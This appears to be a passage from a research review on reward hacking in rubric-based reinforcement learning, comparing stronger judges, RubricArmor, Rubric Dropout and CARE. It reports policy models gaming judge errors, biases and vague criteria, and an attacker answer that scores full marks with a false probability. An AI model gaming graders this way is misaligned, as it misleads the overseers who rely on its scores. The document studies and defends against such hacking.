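| Subject | Weak judge, early in training | Weak judge, late in training | Stronger judge, throughout |
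|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

Late in training, the model trained with the weak judge therefore mostly learned to earn credit it didn't deserve. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

The false credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36.0% of them, the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion that had several requirements. In 34.6% it treated something unstated as stated, and in 29.4% it accepted content that was related but wrong. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, in nearly the same proportions. PRBench's rule that each criterion must test only one thing should prevent many errors of the first kind.

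A stronger judge didn't solve the other problem. In the medical run with that judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics encouraged this, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something was absent.

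The results allow a rough estimate of how much judge errors and incomplete criteria each contributed to the loss of quality. Across the four main runs, ratings of overall quality made without a rubric fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak judge and 0.95 with the stronger one, and by 1.65 and 0.31 in science. Switching to the stronger judge thus avoided 58% of the loss in medicine and 81% in science. Incomplete criteria probably account for most of the rest, although the stronger judge made errors too. Each setting had only one training run, and no people took part in the comparisons without a rubric.

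In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of judge bias by adding a known bias to the reward. One judge scored each answer with the rubric, which gave a clean score. A second judge added 0.5 to the reward if it found a particular feature, such as self-praise. The researchers tried four such features on two datasets with Qwen3-4B. In six of the eight combinations, the total reward kept rising while the clean score fell or stalled.

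Hacking began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It began sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training then reinforced both together. On HealthBench, training without an added bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The experiment shows that judge bias alone can ruin training, but it can't measure the effect of missing criteria because the clean score depends on the same rubric.

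### Attacking a rubric before training

RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rubric Armor*, looks for missing and vague criteria before a policy model can exploit them:

1. A model writes yes/no criteria for a question.
2. An attacker reads them and writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task. It also describes the defect.
3. The judge grades this answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
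4. A quality judge, which doesn't see the criteria, checks that the defect is real and serious.
5. A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the defect.
6. The judge grades the bad answer again. The new rubric replaces the old one only if the answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that good answers would still pass.
7. The loop runs for up to seven rounds, and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change.

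One kind of defect is an omitted criterion. In the paper's example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name. The other kind is a criterion that is too vague. A rubric might require a definition of convergence without specifying what it must contain, so a wrong definition passes.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences. They also tested two reduced versions of the method:

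| Rubrics | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 70.1% |
| Repaired from described defects, with no actual answer | 71.7% |
| Repaired from answers written without a deliberate defect | 72.8% |
| Best competing method | 74.0% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% |

This comes close to the test for control in self-monitoring, since the same model revises the rubric with and without evidence of a failure. Most of the gain required evidence of a confirmed failure. That fits RubricBench, where models that refined their rubrics without such evidence made no progress. The comparison isn't perfect, because the full method also includes a check by the quality judge.

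Longer rubrics don't explain the gain, since the average number of criteria on JudgeBench rose only from 4.36 to 4.66. Accuracy improved by 12 to 13 points on that benchmark's knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions, compared with about two to four points on chat, code and safety questions. The method requires each criterion to state the facts needed for grading, so some of the gain may come from working out the right answer and writing it into the rubric, which improves judging but doesn't protect against tricks.

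The repaired rubrics also trained better models. Yang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 chat questions and measured their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Policy model | Before training | Unrepaired rubrics | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.4% |

The benefit was small for the strongest of the three. The experiment also didn't measure hacking directly, so better scores are only indirect evidence that the rubrics were harder to exploit. In addition, the same model serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so if it misses an error, the later steps are unlikely to catch it.

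### Rubrics for tasks that can't be done

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 tasks that have no answer of the kind the user wants. Each task comes with a closed set of documents, and an honest answer has to say that the documents don't support the requested conclusion.

One task asks for a single probability, to one decimal place and without hedging, that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The task's documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence on hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gives full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trial exists. An attacker gave that number and scored 100, while the honest answer, that the documents provide no such probability, scored 36.

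Qin and colleagues had 11 models write rubrics for 150 of the tasks. For each rubric, Claude Opus 5 wrote an answer designed to score well, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded it alongside an honest one. Opus 5 then checked its own answer against a written statement of what the evidence allows. A rubric failed if that answer was false and scored at least as high as the honest one. Failure rates ranged from 8% for Opus 5's rubrics to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini's.

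The rates were 36% to 98% on 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty. Rubrics that followed the written statements never failed on these tasks, so a rubric can reward honesty on them. But this result was partly guaranteed, because the final check used the same statements.

A general instruction to reward faithful handling of the evidence helped somewhat. On the difficult tasks, failures fell from 16 to 10 for Opus 5, from 19 to 16 for GPT-5.6-sol and from 30 to 22 for Sonnet 5. Only the Sonnet 5 change was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for three comparisons.

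The rates depend heavily on the model that does the final check. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, Opus 5 found 15 failures, Gemini 3.8 Flash found 30 and GPT-5.6-sol found 34. A different checker could have produced much higher figures, so the range of 8% to 26% isn't a reliable estimate of how often generated rubrics reward false answers.

### Removing criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the wording of the criteria but removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at each training step, always leaving at least three criteria. The idea comes from dropout in neural networks, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. If a bulleted summary always earns the point for "well organised", the policy model can learn to open every answer with one. With dropout, the summary earns that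 point only on the steps where the criterion is kept.

All answers to a question must face the same criteria. Suppose that two help-desk answers explain how to reset a password:

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gives the reset link | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Explains where to click | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Is polite | Yes | Yes |
| 4. States how long the email takes | Yes | No |
| 5. Explains what to do if no email arrives | Yes | No |
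| 6. Warns against sharing the link | No | No |

A meets every criterion that B meets, plus two more. If the program drew criteria separately for each, it might grade A on the last three and B on the first three. A would get 2/3 and B would get 1, so training would favour B. If the program grades both on the same criteria, B can never score higher than A. On the last three, A gets 2/3 and B gets 0, and on the first three they tie.

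On average, dropout doesn't change which answers training favours, but it adds noise. Let $\delta_k$ be how far an answer is above its group's average on criterion $k$, and let $w_k$ be the criterion's weight. If the program removes each criterion with probability $f$, the variance of the answer's lead is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

before GRPO standardises the rewards. Take an answer that leads by four points, with half the criteria removed. If the lead comes from one criterion, it is 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2. If it comes from four criteria worth a point each, the average lead is still 2, but the standard deviation is only 1. Dropout may therefore slow the learning of narrow tricks more than the learning of broad improvements. The researchers offer this as an intuition and not as an established explanation.

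They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to separate test questions. With the full rubric, the 8B medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. These are the stronger judge's average scores over steps 400 to 600:

| Model and test | All criteria | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
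|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The paper reports gains of up to 3 percentage points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA. Dropout scored higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons and tied in the other, so it probably helps. But the three-point gain is doubtful, because the researchers ran that setting twice and the second run scored 23.1, slightly below training with all the criteria.

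That repeat also weakens the recommendation to remove 30% to 50% of the criteria. In single runs of the 8B medical model, removing 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% gave scores of 28.7, 29.2, 28.5, 30.1 and 27.7, respectively. If two runs of one setting can differ by three points, these scores don't show which rate is best.

A variant called Block Dropout removes similarly worded criteria together. If two criteria state the same requirement and each is independently removed half the time, both disappear only 25% of the time, so the requirement usually still counts. Removing them as a block raises the chance of losing both to 50%. Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain comes from a comparison with the disappointing repeat run of ordinary dropout. In the earlier pair of runs, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

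Dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak. On ResearchQA, the 8B model's best score was 67.5 with all criteria and 69.8 with half removed, both far above the later average of 57.4. Stopping training at the right time would therefore help more than dropout. Answer length may also explain part of the decline. Late in the science run without dropout, every answer reached the maximum length, the opposite of the bare titles in the essay experiment, and the researchers didn't test a length penalty.

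Developers can find a stopping point by having a strong judge grade a sample from time to time. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no judge. The policy model writes answers with the rubric in view, and a program measures how much less probable the same answers are when the model can't see the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\right]$$

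The average is per token. As the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them, $\Delta$ rises towards zero. In the four main runs, $\Delta$ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising to the end, so it didn't show when the panel's score had peaked.

### Evolving criteria around a reference answer

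Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, combine repair with training. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a reference answer, or anchor, for each prompt, with the rubric in view. Two other models check the anchors, and only those that both accept can enter the training set. During training, a judge compares the policy model's highest-scoring answer with the anchor:

- If the answer earned credit through a trick, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a new one that acts as a veto. Any answer that fails a veto gets zero, much as a fault can cancel the reward in EvoRS.
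- If it finds no trick, the judge turns the most important difference between the two answers into a sharper criterion.

In one case, the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric specified only "a script", and the policy model wrote Python code. Because the anchor was a broadcast script, the judge detected the exploit and added a veto on programming scripts. In another case, the sharper criterion required at least two named studies on how music affects plants. That improves on a vague request for detail, but it also rewards the presence of studies, which a model could invent.

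With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, CARE scored 83.9 on InfoBench, a test of following instructions, compared with 81.2 for training with the fixed rubric and 79.0 for Online Rubrics. Using vetoes without anchors lowered the score from 82.9 to 77.4. In an audit, two frontier models both agreed with the judge's decisions about tricks 95.2% of the time when the judge had the anchor and 65.3% when it didn't. This is good evidence that a judge monitors better with a concrete example of honest work.

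The win rate against the anchors rose from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300 in each of three repeated runs, while with the fixed rubric it peaked near step 100 and then declined. This gain could partly reflect imitation of the anchors, but the model's win rate against Qwen3-8B, which was not used in training, also rose from 16% to 69%.

### Cost and coverage

None of the three papers compares its method with either of the others. Their designs still suggest which failures each can catch:

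| Method | Extra cost | Failures it can catch | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger training judge | A more expensive call for every answer | False credit | Missing criteria |
| RubricArmor | Up to seven rounds per question, once | Missing or vague criteria that the attacker finds | Tricks the attacker doesn't think of |
| Rubric Dropout | No extra judge calls | Tricks that depend on one or two criteria | Missing criteria, and tricks that satisfy many criteria at once |
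| CARE | One anchor per question and 41% more time per step | Tricks in the best-scoring answers | Faults that the anchor shares |

RubricArmor may also protect against some judge errors. The same judge, GPT-4.1-mini, graded both the attacks and the training answers, so if it wrongly passed a bad answer, the repair model could reword the criterion until the judge failed that answer. That protection might not carry over to another judge.

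Rubric Dropout requires the fewest resources of these methods, but it can't add missing criteria. If no criterion in the rubric penalises false claims, no random selection of criteria will either. CARE can add such a criterion after the problem appears, but the change takes effect only when training returns to the same prompt, about 94 steps later in the experiments.

Impossible tasks are difficult for both RubricArmor and CARE. RubricArmor's quality judge isn't given the faulty rubric, so it might identify 0.0% as a false answer about ivermectin. In CARE, GPT-4.1 is given the rubric when it writes the anchors, so a rubric that requires a number could lead it to write an anchor with the same error. CARE's checks on the anchors might catch this. Neither method's experiments include ImpossibleRubrics.
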